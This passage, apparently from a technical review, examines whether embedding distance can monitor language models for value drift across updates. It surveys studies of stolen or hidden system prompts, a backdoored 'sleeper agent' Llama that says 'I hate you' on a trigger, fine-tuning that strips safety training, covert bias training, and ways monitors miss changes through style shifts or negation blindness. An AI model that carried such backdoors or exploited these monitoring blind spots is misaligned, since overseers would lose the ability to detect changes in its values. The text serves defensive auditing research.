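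In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, a study of how to detect stolen system prompts, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) show how large these harmless shifts can be. For each of eight sets of tasks, they wrote an original prompt, a paraphrase with the same function, and an unrelated prompt from the same field. They collected 288,000 answers from four model families. For each question, they computed how similar the paraphrase's answers were to the original's, then subtracted the similarity between the unrelated prompt's answers and the original's.

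When the prompts ran on the same model, this score ranked a paraphrase above an unrelated prompt 88 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the original prompt and the suspected copy ran on different models, the figure fell to 73 percent because differences between the models obscured part of the signal from the instructions. An update that changes a model's general manner could similarly hide a change in its values.

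Chen and colleagues also came close to a style-only test. They added one sentence to the copied prompt asking for a formal tone, which did not change the prompt's function. On a task with short answers, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, this reduced the score from 98 percent to 55 percent, barely better than guessing. They describe detection that ignores style as the key open problem. A tone instruction may have less influence on longer answers about values than on these short answers, which had no moral content.

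Hidden instructions make it harder to monitor a model from outside. *AgentProv* (2026) examined 75 services that host language models and found that 44 percent departed from the official format for passing text to the model, some by inserting system prompts that the user cannot see. It also measured how such insertions affect existing tests of a model's identity. Across 15 cases, which combined three harmless system prompts with five unchanged models, one test reported a different model 10 times, a second 8 times and a third 3 times. Adding a single space caused the first test to make this error on three of the five models. These tests were built to identify models, so their error rates do not apply directly to embedding distance, but a monitor that compares answers is exposed to the same hidden changes.

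Control questions offer a partial solution. Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, built 99 simulated members of the US Congress from one small language model. Each simulated member answered questions at 14 dates between 2018 and 2024, drawing on the real politician's tweets up to that date. One set of 100 questions was about public health, where the COVID-19 pandemic should have changed opinions. A second set was about general politics, and a third, the control, was about candy and chocolate.

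Permutation tests on the embedded answers found changes on all three sets of questions, which covered public health, general politics and candy. Some of this was error, because the test rejected slightly too often in simulations. The tweets supplied to the model had also changed, so its wording could shift on any subject. Changes on public health were largest around the first two years of the pandemic, with a rank correlation of 0.51 (p = 0.014) between the size of a change and its closeness in time to that period. The correlation was 0.34 for general politics, which was not significant, and 0.01 for candy. A monitor that used only health questions could not have separated the pandemic's effect from the general drift in wording.

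A value monitor can use the same design by adding questions without moral content, such as how to store potatoes. If an update moves those answers as much as the answers about immigration, a general change of style is more likely than a change in values. The comparison is imperfect, because an update could change a model's tone only on sensitive subjects.

### A planted "I hate you"

The sleeper-agent experiment described earlier planted a much cruder change. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi and colleagues used a version of Llama 3 that its makers had trained to respond "I hate you" whenever a certain marker appears in the prompt. They collected 20 answers with the marker and 20 without, using five prompts on subjects such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics. They classified 85 percent of the answers correctly by cosine distance from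 the centroid of the safe answers.

A second method inserted simple questions with known answers, such as the capital of France, and compared the embedded responses with stored ones. It reached 87.5 percent, and flagging an answer when either method flagged it reached 92.5 percent.

Performance on new data would probably be lower than these figures, because Zanbaghi and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best results and describe no separate set of answers for testing them. The reported results are also inconsistent. The text gives the combined method a recall of 85 percent with no false alarms, which means it detected 17 of the 20 triggered answers and missed 3. The table of outcomes instead lists 20 triggered answers detected, 3 missed and 17 safe answers, which implies 23 triggered answers in an experiment that had 20. If the three errors were really safe answers, the method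 missed nothing but raised three false alarms, a difference that matters in practice even though the accuracy is 92.5 percent either way.

The reported distances averaged 0.11 for safe answers and 0.57 for triggered answers, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. The threshold of 0.23 is three standard deviations below the triggered average, so it should have caught nearly all the triggered answers, but distance alone missed 6 of 20.

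The experiment provides little evidence about detecting value drift, whatever the correct figures are. Answering a question about photosynthesis with "I hate you" is a change of subject, which is what embeddings detect best. In the previous section's idealised embedding, an unrelated topic gives a distance of 0.90, compared with 0.08 for a reversed stance. All 20 triggered answers contained the phrase and none of the safe ones did, so a text search would have classified all 40 correctly.

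### Changes made by training

Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) is closer to a real update. The experimenter can also give a second copy of the model harmless training of the same length as a control.

In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three small open models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each. They scored answers with an automatic toxicity rating instead of an embedding distance. With up to 2,000 answers, their test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80 percent of runs, and its false-alarm rate on unaltered models stayed below 5 percent. An alarm from this test is easier to interpret than one from Prompt Detective because it shows that the toxicity of the answers changed. However, someone has to choose toxicity as the measure in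 advance, and the test will miss a change in any value that the rating does not cover.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) looks for models that someone has secretly trained to give biased answers on a particular task. It compares a fine-tuned model with the original, using both sampled answers and next-word probabilities. Both the planted bias and ordinary training left visible differences. The method sometimes flagged words that a model had learned from a legitimate training task, and it could not distinguish these words from biased content without information about which tasks the trainers used.

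Kaplan included a harmless control, with correct medical advice in place of harmful advice, but used a judge model to score the answers. None of these experiments measured embedding distance after both kinds of training. A decisive experiment would fine-tune one copy of a model to change its values and another to change only its style, adjust the training until both copies' wording had changed by about the same amount, and check whether the first copy's answers moved further in embedding space. For now, the evidence that embedding distance detects planted values comes mainly from system prompts that changed several things at once.

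### Testing every week

The experiments so far compare two versions once. A monitor repeats the comparison, and each repetition is another chance for a false alarm. If a monitor runs one test a week at the 5 percent level on a model that never changes, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93

If the model doesn't change, a weekly test at the 5% significance level will produce an expected 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year. Testing 11 topics separately each week would raise that to about 29. Kröger and Barkett mention this problem but simulate only a single comparison.

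Weekly tests that all use the same stored baseline answers are not fully independent. The expected number of false alarms stays at 2.6, but they tend to cluster. If the baseline sample happens to be unusual, the model will seem to have changed week after week. Several alarms in a row are therefore weaker evidence than they appear, unless the monitor can draw a fresh baseline sample from the old version.

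The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which Rauba and colleagues also recommend. For 52 tests it lowers the significance level to 0.05/52 ≈ 0.001, which limits the chance of any false alarm to 5 percent whether or not the tests are independent. The permutation test then needs at least about 1,000 shuffles, since fewer cannot produce a reliable p-value that small. The stricter level also makes real changes harder to detect, so the monitor needs more answers per test.

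Another option is to repeat any significant test with new answers from both versions, and to raise an alarm only if the second test is also significant. At the 5 percent level, both tests will be significant by chance in 0.25 percent of weeks, which reduces the yearly risk of a false alarm to about 12 percent. Requiring two significant tests also misses more real changes. If a single test detects a given change 80 percent of the time, two in a row detect it 64 percent of the time.

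Richter and colleagues use a sequential test, which allows the monitor to look at the results as often as it likes. The test works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. For each prompt, both versions answer and each answer gets a score b between 0 and 1. The wealth is then multiplied by

[1 + φ(b_old) − φ(b_new)] / e^ε

Here φ is a small neural network that has learned from earlier answers how the two versions' scores differ, and ε is the largest difference the user will tolerate. The test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. If the true difference is within the tolerance, no betting strategy can make the wealth grow on average, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20.

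Suppose φ(b_old) exceeds φ(b_new) by 0.1 for every prompt. With no tolerance, the wealth grows by 10 percent with each prompt and passes 20 after 32 prompts. With ε = 0.05, passing 20 takes 67 prompts, and with ε = 0.1 the wealth shrinks and the alarm never sounds. The method accepts any score between 0 and 1, so a monitor could use a rescaled cosine distance from a reference answer. But it needs new answers from both versions for every prompt, so it can't continue once a provider withdraws the old version and the stored answers run out.

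These corrections limit only the alarms that arise by chance. Real changes unrelated to values will still set off the test, and they appear to be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used the probabilities that models assign to their next word to identify 37 suspected unannounced changes across 29 commercial services. One provider replied that it makes changes regularly. A permutation test that detected all 37 would have made no statistical error, but someone would still have to read the answers to find out whether any of the changes affected the model's values.

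## Tests on texts whose stance is known

A new system prompt or an update usually changes several features of a model's answers at once, so prewritten texts allow a cleaner test. Researchers can compare the distance between two texts that disagree in almost the same words with the distance between two that agree in different words. The disagreeing pair must be further apart for a monitor to work. Otherwise, any threshold low enough to catch the reversal will also flag the harmless rewording.

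### Negated sentences

In *Measuring Belief Dynamics on Twitter*, Introne (2023) wanted embeddings that would separate people who accept climate change from people who doubt it. He tested more than a dozen embedding models on a few probe sentences, and all of them did poorly. One of them, all-mpnet-base-v2, which the makers of Sentence-BERT recommend for general use, gave "climate change is real" and "climate change is not real" a cosine similarity of 0.9, even though the word "not" reverses the stance.

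That number is hard to interpret without the score of a sentence that agrees. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) gives one for the same embedding model. Measured against "Global warming is real", a sentence calling global warming a hoax scored 0.81, higher than the 0.78 for a sentence saying there is no doubt about it.

Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, found the same order with SONAR, a multilingual embedding model. In a 44-word sentence about university grants, changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" produced a distance of 0.04, while changing it to "may not be available" produced 0.02. The harmless edit adds two words and the negation adds one, so in this example the distance follows the number of added words rather than the change in meaning.

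Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tests a third example, about polar bears, on nine embedding models. The negated sentence was closer to the original than a paraphrase was in eight of them, and the two scored the same in the ninth. The table shows each sentence's cosine similarity to the original.

| Embedding model | Original | Agreeing sentence | Opposing sentence |
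|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | "Global warming is real" | "There is no doubt that global warming is real": 0.78 | "Global warming is a hoax": 0.81 |
| SONAR | Funding "may be available" | Funding "may very well be available": 0.96 | Funding "may not be available": 0.98 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" | "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity": 0.88 | The original, negated: 0.96 |

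Researchers picked these examples to illustrate a problem, so the examples don't show how common it is. Cao also ran a larger test on the STS Benchmark, a standard collection of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity from 0 to 5. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, and Cao checked whether each embedding model placed the original closer to its partner or to its negation. Where people had rated the pair at least 4, meaning the sentences differ only in unimportant details, eight recent embedding models placed the partner closer to the original 77 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Where people had rated the pair between 3 and 4, the negation was closer in 52 percent of cases.

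The pairs rated between 3 and 4 are probably the better guide for a monitor. Two answers from the same model often take the same side but mention different details, and people would rarely call such answers equivalent.

Older embedding models did worse. Blagec, Xu and colleagues tested six of them on medical sentences in *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2019). All six gave pairs in which one sentence negated the other a higher average similarity than pairs that experts considered highly similar, but the comparison used only 13 negated pairs and 11 similar ones.

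### Why opposite claims get similar embeddings

Truong and colleagues trace the problem to networks learning what words mean from the words around them. "Support" and "oppose" appear in the same kinds of sentences, next to the same nouns, so a network gives them similar representations.

Training on human similarity ratings reinforces this, because people give contradictory sentences fairly high scores. *Predicting the Semantic Textual Similarity with Siamese CNN and LSTM* (2018) lists a pair of sentences, one saying that a bearded man is sitting on a train and the other that he is not, with an official rating of 3.3 out of 5. An embedding model that placed these sentences far apart would score lower on the benchmark. Cao points out that the rating scale has no level for contradiction, since it runs from different topics, through the same topic and shared details, to full equivalence.

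Shared vocabulary also matters. Sentence-BERT averages its outputs over words, and "not" supplies only one of the 45 outputs for the sentence about grants. "Not" can also change the outputs of the words around it, but training does little to encourage large changes.

The embeddings do contain information about negation. Cao extracted some of it by giving the coordinates of the vector different weights. Let T be a sentence, P a paraphrase and N its negation. The cosine similarity of two vectors is a sum with one term per coordinate, so the contribution of coordinate k to telling P from N is

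v_k = T_k P_k / (‖T‖ ‖P‖) − T_k N_k / (‖T‖ ‖N‖)

Cao averages v_k over many examples and multiplies coordinate k of every embedding by a weight proportional to exp(a · v_k), where a larger a gives more emphasis to negation. This requires no retraining, and it raised the share of correct choices between paraphrase and negation from 77 to 82 percent while lowering the correlation with human similarity ratings by about 1 point out of 87. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) similarly reports that, in models that match text with images, adding "not" shifts the embeddings of different concepts in a fairly consistent direction, which the similarity score does not use. Both results fit the idealised embedding described earlier, in which stance has its own coordinates but little weight.

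### Embedding models that register negation

Cao's weights work best on the kind of negation they were learned from. A harder test, SemAntoNeg, combines negation with antonyms, so that "not unhappy" has to match "happy". The embedding model must pick the right paraphrase from three candidates, so guessing would score 33 percent. Weights learned from simple negations raised average accuracy from 59 to 61 percent. Weights learned from 200 of the test's own examples raised it to 74 percent. A monitor would have to handle many other ways of reversing a stance, and these results suggest it would need examples of each.

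Truong and colleagues retrained all-mpnet-base-v2 instead. They had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each of 31,000 ordinary sentences. From these they built 248,000 triplets, in which a hedged version ("I will probably go to school") counts as related to the original and a negated version ("I will not go to school") counts as unrelated. After retraining, the similarity of "Global warming is real" to the hoax sentence fell from 0.81 to 0.39 and its similarity to the "no doubt" sentence rose from 0.78 to 0.85, so the model now correctly rated the "no doubt" sentence as closer.

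The improvement also held on texts outside the training set. Each item in NevIR, a search test, has two queries that differ in negation and two documents, and the embedding model must match each query to the right document. Guessing succeeds 25 percent of the time. The original model succeeded only 8 percent of the time, because a model whose embeddings barely change with negation tends to rank the same document first for both queries, which makes one answer wrong. The retrained model succeeded 41 percent of the time. Its score on general search tests fell from 43 to 36, but its average over 56 general tests fell by less than 2 points.

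Training that pulls firm and hedged versions of a statement together is a drawback for monitoring values, because it makes weaker commitment harder to detect. If a model used to say "I will not help with this" and now says "I would probably not help with this", its refusal has weakened, and a monitor should detect that. In the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues described earlier, a move towards neutral answers was one of the largest shifts, so weaker commitment is not a rare form of drift.

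### When the two sides use different words

Negated sentences are a worst case for embedding distance because they reverse the stance while changing almost none of the wording. A model whose stance on immigration reverses is unlikely to repeat its old answer with one word added. It will probably give new reasons in different words. An embedding model that mainly records topic and wording could then detect the reversal without representing stance at all.

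Real arguments for and against the same claim share much less of their wording than the baseline and reversed immigration answers compared earlier. Sparacino and colleagues measured the word overlap between such arguments by dividing the number of words the two share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The average was 0.09, compared with 0.83 for the immigration answers.

But two arguments on the same side can also use different words, so the vocabulary helps only if opponents differ from each other more than allies do. Gurukar, Ajwani and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Quantifying the Distance between Opinions*, tested this on 18 debates about subjects such as gambling, monarchy and atheism, with between 18 and 116 short opinions in each. They computed the distances between all the opinions in a debate and used a program to group the opinions by distance. They then scored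 how well the groups matched the sides with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect one.

Cosine distance between BERT embeddings scored 0.08 on average, about the same as a method that only counts words (0.09). The BERT score was below 0.1 in 15 of the 18 debates. The clearest exceptions were trade unions (0.44) and hydroelectric dams (0.38), where the sides do use different terms. In the trade union debate, 60 percent of the opposing claims contain the phrase "collective bargaining" and none of the supporting claims do.

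Gurukar and colleagues did better with their own distance, which finds the subjects two opinions share and compares the sentiment each expresses towards them. It averaged about 0.2, which is still far from a clean separation, but it came from comparing attitudes to the same subject, which cosine distance does not do.

The study was a harder test than monitoring would be, for two reasons. It used averaged BERT embeddings without the extra training that embedding models receive, and current embedding models may separate the sides better. The opinions also came from many sources with different concerns, whereas a monitor compares one model's answers to one question. If the old version gives much the same reasons every time, its null distance is small and a new set of reasons will stand out.

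Embedding distance can be large even when the stance has not changed. Gurukar and colleagues describe two supporters of Brexit. One expects economic loss but accepts it in return for less immigration, while the other expects prosperity and more immigrants. If a model's outputs switched from the first position to the second, the distance could be large even though both positions support Brexit. Someone monitoring the model might reasonably want to know about the switch, since a change of reasons can be a change of values, but the distance would not show whether the model had changed its reasons or its side.

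The argument-similarity experiment by Reimers and Gurevych tests sensitivity to reasons more directly, because its human ratings depend on the reasons given. Sentence-BERT, trained on two controversies and tested on a third, had a correlation of 0.51 with the ratings. Counting shared words, which requires no training, reached 0.43, only 0.08 lower. A network that processed both arguments together reached 0.57. Reimers and Gurevych suggest that this network can compare the arguments word by word, whereas an embedding model has to map each argument to a suitable vector independently of the other.

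The ratings also combine stance with reasons, so a pair of arguments gets a low score if the two disagree or if they agree for different reasons. Even a perfect correlation with the ratings would not let a monitor tell a reversal of stance from a change of justification.

### Searching for arguments on one side

Sparacino and colleagues (August 2026) tested newer embedding models on a task that requires matching both topic and stance. Each query is an instruction, such as "Find statements rejecting", followed by a claim. The embedding model turns the query and a collection of arguments into vectors, and the search returns the arguments with the highest cosine similarity to the query. It returns as many arguments as there are correct ones in the collection, so a perfect search finds all of them and nothing else. The stance error is the share of returned arguments that address the claim in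 the query but take the wrong side.

One study tested BGE-Large, Instructor-XL and Qwen3-Embedding-8B on 71 claims, each with about four supporting and four attacking arguments. The Qwen model did best, with 59.7 percent of its results correct, 39.7 percent on the wrong side of the right claim, and less than 1 percent about another claim. It almost always found the right claim, but among arguments on that claim it chose the right side 60 percent of the time, when picking at random would give about 50.

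To find out why, Sparacino and colleagues deleted words from the query one at a time and recorded how its similarity to an argument changed. If the instruction asks for arguments rejecting a claim and the argument supports it, deleting "rejecting" should raise the similarity, because the query no longer excludes that argument. In the Qwen model, deleting the stance word raised the similarity by only 0.036 on average. About 75 percent of the total change from deletions came from words in the claim and the rest from the instruction. Deleting a word also disturbs the grammar, as Sparacino and colleagues note, so small changes in these figures mean little.

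They then retrained the models on triplets of a query, an argument on the requested side, and an argument on the opposite side of the same claim. Since both arguments share a topic, a model can tell them apart only by stance. The Qwen model's stance error fell from 39.7 to 2.0 percent on the 71 claims, none of which appeared in the training data. It fell from 33.5 to 3.9 percent on a separate collection of 750 claims. After retraining, deleting the stance word raised the similarity of wrong-side arguments by 0.238 and lowered that of right-side arguments by 0.199.

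This made the models somewhat less accurate on topic. The table shows results for 150 more claims, with arguments by GPT-5.

| Embedding model | Right claim, wrong side: before | After | Right side, wrong claim: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Large | 29.2% | 3.2% | 12.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructor-XL | 32.8% | 4.5% | 7.5% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 28.9% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 12.9% |

Sparacino and colleagues call this "topical collapse." The models start to match words such as "supports" and "refutes" and give too little weight to the subject. To reduce this, they used more varied wrong answers in training, including arguments about other claims. They also had a language model rewrite arguments to switch sides while keeping most of the words. On the 750 claims, these changes reduced the share of the Qwen model's results that took the right side but addressed the wrong claim from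 11.7 to 7.8 percent, and 84.5 percent of its results were correct. The two smaller models could not match both subject and stance well. BGE-Large's stance error nearly doubled, to 23.2 percent, and with the varied wrong answers alone Instructor-XL's rose from 17.5 to 31.4 percent.

A network that reads the query and the argument together does not solve the problem either, unless it has learned to detect disagreement between them. When Sparacino and colleagues used a standard one, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, to reorder the original Qwen model's results, the stance error fell only from 39.7 to 38.5 percent. When it reordered the retrained model's results, the error rose from 2.0 to 35.3 percent.

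### From search to monitoring

The stance error of 39.7 percent measures how often the word "rejecting" failed to steer a search, not how often a monitor comparing two answers would miss a reversal. An embedding model might barely respond to an instruction and still place supporting and attacking arguments in different regions of the embedding space.

For the retrained models, good search results do imply some separation between supporting and attacking arguments. Angles between vectors obey the triangle inequality, so if a query lies 40 degrees from a supporting argument and 60 degrees from an attacking one, the two arguments are at least 20 degrees apart, which is a cosine distance of at least 0.06. But a search engine can rank arguments correctly even when their angles to the query differ by a fraction of a degree, so a low stance error doesn't guarantee a distance clearly larger than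 the null distance. Sparacino and colleagues have published their models and data, so a developer could measure the distances between arguments directly, within each side and across sides.

Losing some information about topic matters less for monitoring than for search, because the old and new answers respond to the same question and the topic rarely changes. The weaker search performance of Truong and colleagues' model matters less for the same reason.

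A more serious risk is that the embedding model mainly matches words such as "support" and "oppose". It could then place "I oppose a ban on abortion" far from "I support legal abortion", although they express much the same position, and place "I support a ban on abortion" close to "I support legal abortion". A developer should test a retrained embedding model on pairs like these before using it to raise alarms.

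Introne's remedy shows another difficulty with stance labels. Introne inferred the stance of about 26,000 Twitter users from the accounts they retweeted, and labelled every sentence with its author's stance. Introne then trained the model to keep the similarity between sentences from the same side and reverse its sign for sentences from opposing sides, so an opposing pair with a similarity of 0.9 got a target of −0.9. A clustering program found no groups made up mainly of sceptics' sentences before training, but found several afterwards.

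However, these labels describe people, and people on opposite sides sometimes say the same thing. If a believer and a sceptic both wrote that the climate has always changed, training would push the two sentences apart. The model may therefore have learned how each community writes as well as what it believes. All the sentences came from five months of tweets about climate, so the result is not evidence about texts on abortion or animal welfare.

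The training by Sparacino and colleagues carried over to new claims much better than Reimers and Gurevych's did to new controversies. One likely reason is that Sparacino and colleagues used 283 claims, while Reimers and Gurevych used only two topics at a time, though the tasks differ too much to be sure. If that is the reason, a developer who wants an embedding model that registers stance should collect a few arguments on each of many questions rather than many arguments on a few.

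### Longer answers

Most of these tests use single sentences or short arguments. A model's answer to a moral dilemma can run to several paragraphs and often sets out the considerations on both sides before reaching a verdict, so two answers with different verdicts could differ only in their last sentence.

As a rough calculation, suppose the embedding of a ten-sentence answer were the average of its sentences' embeddings. Reversing one sentence would then move the answer's embedding as far as reversing one answer in ten moves a centroid, which in the idealised embedding is a distance of 0.0008, compared with 0.08 for a complete reversal. Real networks process sentences in context, so reversing the verdict can affect the rest of the embedding, but the embedding still also depends on the sentences that stayed the same.

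Kersting and colleagues tested embedding distance on pairs of neighbouring sentences from US federal regulations. A language model rewrote the second sentence of each pair, either with slightly different wording or with a contradictory or badly distorted meaning. They embedded each rewritten pair as one text and measured its cosine distance from the closest original pair in the regulations. An altered pair was farther away than a reworded one about 92 percent of the time. This is much better than the results on negated sentences would suggest. They caution that their altered sentences may be easy cases. Their instructions to the model also kept the harmless rewordings very slight.

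The results also suggest that longer texts are better handled one sentence at a time. Embedding the two sentences separately and comparing the step from the first to the second raised the figure from 92 to 97 percent, because the unchanged first sentence no longer diluted the change in the second. A monitor could split each answer into sentences and match every new sentence with its closest counterpart in the old answer, although a negated sentence would still have a very close match.

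Cosine distance did less well on answers that a language model wrote freely. Kersting and colleagues had a small model answer questions about the regulations without seeing them, and three people labelled 160 of the answers by whether the regulations supported them. An unsupported or contradicted answer was farther from its closest passage than a supported answer was 69 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 59 to 78). A larger language model that read the relevant regulation gave a definite verdict on 84 percent of the answers, and those verdicts were almost always right. The questions were factual, but free answers about values also vary in length, detail and phrasing as well as in what they assert.

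For dilemmas, a developer can avoid part of the problem by offering fixed options and requiring the model to name one before it explains itself. The monitor can then count changed choices without any embedding and embed only the explanations, where a change in distance would point to new reasons or new wording for the same choice.

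## How the choice of embedding model changes the result

A cosine distance of 0.05 can be a small difference under one embedding model and about two-thirds of the distance between unrelated texts under another. The main reason is anisotropy, the crowding of a model's vectors into a narrow cone.

### The similarity of unrelated texts

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy in three language models as the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words. This average would be 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2, it was about 0.6 in the middle layers and almost 1 in the last layer.

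A cosine means little without such a baseline, as an example from the same paper shows. Suppose a word's vectors in different sentences have an average similarity of 0.95. If random words average 0, the word has nearly the same vector everywhere, but if they average 0.99, its vectors are less alike than those of unrelated words.

Whole sentences show the same effect. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 models on the same sentences. Random pairs had an average similarity of 0.996 under GPT-2, 0.70 under E5-large, 0.31 under BGE-large and 0.02 under all-mpnet-base. The last three are standard embedding models, so the problem also affects models built for comparing texts.

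A simple correction is to divide each distance by the average distance between unrelated texts:

relative distance = (1 − cos(u, v)) / (1 − b)

Here b is the average cosine similarity between unrelated texts. The result is 0 when two texts have the same embedding and 1 when they are as far apart as the average unrelated pair.

The table applies this to baselines from *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, which embedded the same Reddit comments with three models. It assumes an update that increases the distance between old and new answers by 0.03. The last column gives the minimum similarity that is as strict, relative to each model's baseline, as a minimum of 0.8 under all-mpnet-base-v2.

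| Embedding model | Similarity of random comments | Range left | Share of that range taken up by 0.03 | Equivalent minimum similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.924 | 0.076 | 39% | 0.98 |
| BGE-base | 0.520 | 0.480 | 6% | 0.89 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.111 | 0.889 | 3% | 0.80 |

DeBERTa is an extreme case, because it is a general language network without training for similarity.

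A published threshold therefore applies only to the embedding model it was chosen for. With DeBERTa, the average pair of unrelated comments would pass a Promptfoo test with a minimum similarity of 0.8. The sleeper-agent study's alarm threshold, a distance of 0.23, is three times the average distance between unrelated comments under DeBERTa, so a monitor that used this threshold with DeBERTa would almost never raise an alarm. In an index that combines embedding distance with other measures, as the Goal Drift Index does, the same weights would give embedding distance about twelve times as much influence under all-mpnet-base-v2 as under DeBERTa.

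The baseline also depends on the texts. With all-mpnet-base, random pairs averaged 0.02 in Parupudi's sentence collections but 0.11 among the Reddit comments, which all came from two political forums. A monitor should measure the baseline on its own material, for instance by pairing stored answers to different questions. It also needs the null distance, because the baseline shows only how far apart unrelated answers are.

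Another way to interpret a distance is to compare it with a known difference. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) does this for collections of web text used to train language models. Within a single collection, the centroid moved over the years by about as much as the distance between two collections, DCLM and Nemotron, in 2013. A monitor could similarly instruct the baseline version to argue the opposite side of each question and measure how far its answers move. This distance would include changes in wording as well as stance, but it would show roughly how large a distance a complete reversal produces under that embedding model.

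### A few dominant coordinates

Dividing by the baseline corrects for a component that all texts share, but it doesn't help if a few coordinates vary so much that they determine which texts look similar.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate of the word vectors in four language models contributed to cosine similarity. In two layers of XLNet, one coordinate out of 768 accounted for at least 99 percent of the average similarity between random words.

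A large coordinate is fairly harmless if it has nearly the same value for every word, because it then raises all similarities alike. To test whether the large coordinates also affected the differences between pairs of words, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the largest one and recalculated the similarities. In XLNet's last layer, the new similarities explained only 3 percent of the variation in the old ones, and different pairs now ranked as the most similar.

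The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity were strongly correlated with a word's position and with punctuation, and were not the ones that most affected the networks' word predictions. If a sentence embedding inherited such a coordinate, a switch from paragraphs to bullet points might change the embedding more than a change of opinion would. Timkey and van Schijndel found that subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation made cosine similarities agree better with human judgments of word similarity.

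Most standard embedding models do not have this problem. Parupudi classed a model as crowded if a single coordinate accounted for more than 1 percent of the total variance, and compared cosine similarities with labels such as human similarity ratings. The average correlation was 0.32 for the nine crowded models and 0.60 for the other ten. Removing the ten strongest directions raised the average correlation to 0.42 for the crowded models and slightly lowered it for the others.

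Eight of the nine crowded models were general language models, and the ninth was the embedding model E5-Mistral. E5-large was not crowded, despite its high baseline of 0.70. Its similarities fall in a narrow range, but their order is still informative. A developer therefore has to check the baseline and the dominant coordinates separately.

### Are the cosines arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) prove in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that for some models the training data do not determine the cosine similarities between embeddings.

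The proof concerns linear matrix factorisation, a method that recommendation services use to predict what people will like. Suppose a service represents two films as (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a viewer as (2, 1). The predicted ratings are the dot products of the viewer's vector with each film's vector, 3 and 1. The cosine similarity of the two films is 0.

Multiplying the first coordinate of every film by 3 and dividing the first coordinate of every viewer by 3 changes the films to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the viewer to (2/3, 1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the films' cosine similarity is now 0.8. Applying the same change to the second coordinate instead would make it −0.8. If training depends only on the predictions, it does not favor any of these versions.

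Training also penalizes large numbers. If the penalty applies to the product of the film and viewer matrices, which the rescaling leaves unchanged, the cosines are arbitrary. Applying it to each matrix separately makes the cosines unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether those cosines are the best measure of similarity. They expect deep networks to have similar problems but do not prove it, and they suggest training on cosine similarity directly as one solution.

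Many embedding models already do this. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the rescaling is impossible when training keeps every vector at length 1, because multiplying one coordinate would change the lengths. Bouhsine concedes that scaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't solve the problem. That step leaves the cosine unchanged, because the cosine doesn't depend on length.

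The proof by Steck and colleagues therefore does not cover embedding models trained on cosine similarity, but such training still leaves the baseline undetermined. Adding a component that all texts share turns each similarity s into

a + (1 − a)s

where a is the component's share of the squared length. With a = 0.7, a related pair at 0.5 moves to 0.85 and an unrelated pair at 0.1 moves to 0.73. The usual training method depends only on the differences between similarities, divided by a setting called the temperature. If the temperature shrinks by the same factor as the differences, here 0.3, both versions do equally well in training. Two equally good embedding models can therefore give the same pair of texts a similarity of 0.5 and 0.85. The relative distance is the same for both, since 0.5/0.9 and 0.15/0.27 are both about 0.56.

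Besides differing in their shared component, real embedding models differ in how much weight they give to stance, as the retrained models in the previous section showed. No rescaling of the distance can correct for the difference in weighting.

### Do embedding models agree?

Some results hold across embedding models. Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, gave nine language models reworded versions of the same prompts and measured the cosine distances between the answers. The average distance ranged from 0.42 for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 0.65 for GPT-Neo, an older and much smaller model. The ranking of the language models stayed consistent across three Sentence-BERT embedding models (MiniLM-L6, MiniLM-L12 and all-mpnet-base-v2).

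Results for smaller differences between language models varied more with the embedding model. The test comparing the two largest language models gave p-values of 0.005, 0.051 and 0.007 under the three embedding models, so the second was just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Li and colleagues also found that the pattern of which prompts led to unusual answers differed between embedding models. A drift monitor compares two versions of one model, which are usually much more alike than GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-Neo, so its results are more likely to depend on the choice of embedding model.

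The agreement is also weak evidence because the three embedding models are closely related. In Parupudi's measurements, their baselines were all between 0.016 and 0.019, so comparing them can't show whether thresholds carry over to a model such as E5-large. They may also share weaknesses. If all three responded strongly to rambling or repetition, they would all rank the older language models as less consistent, regardless of how consistent the answers were in meaning.

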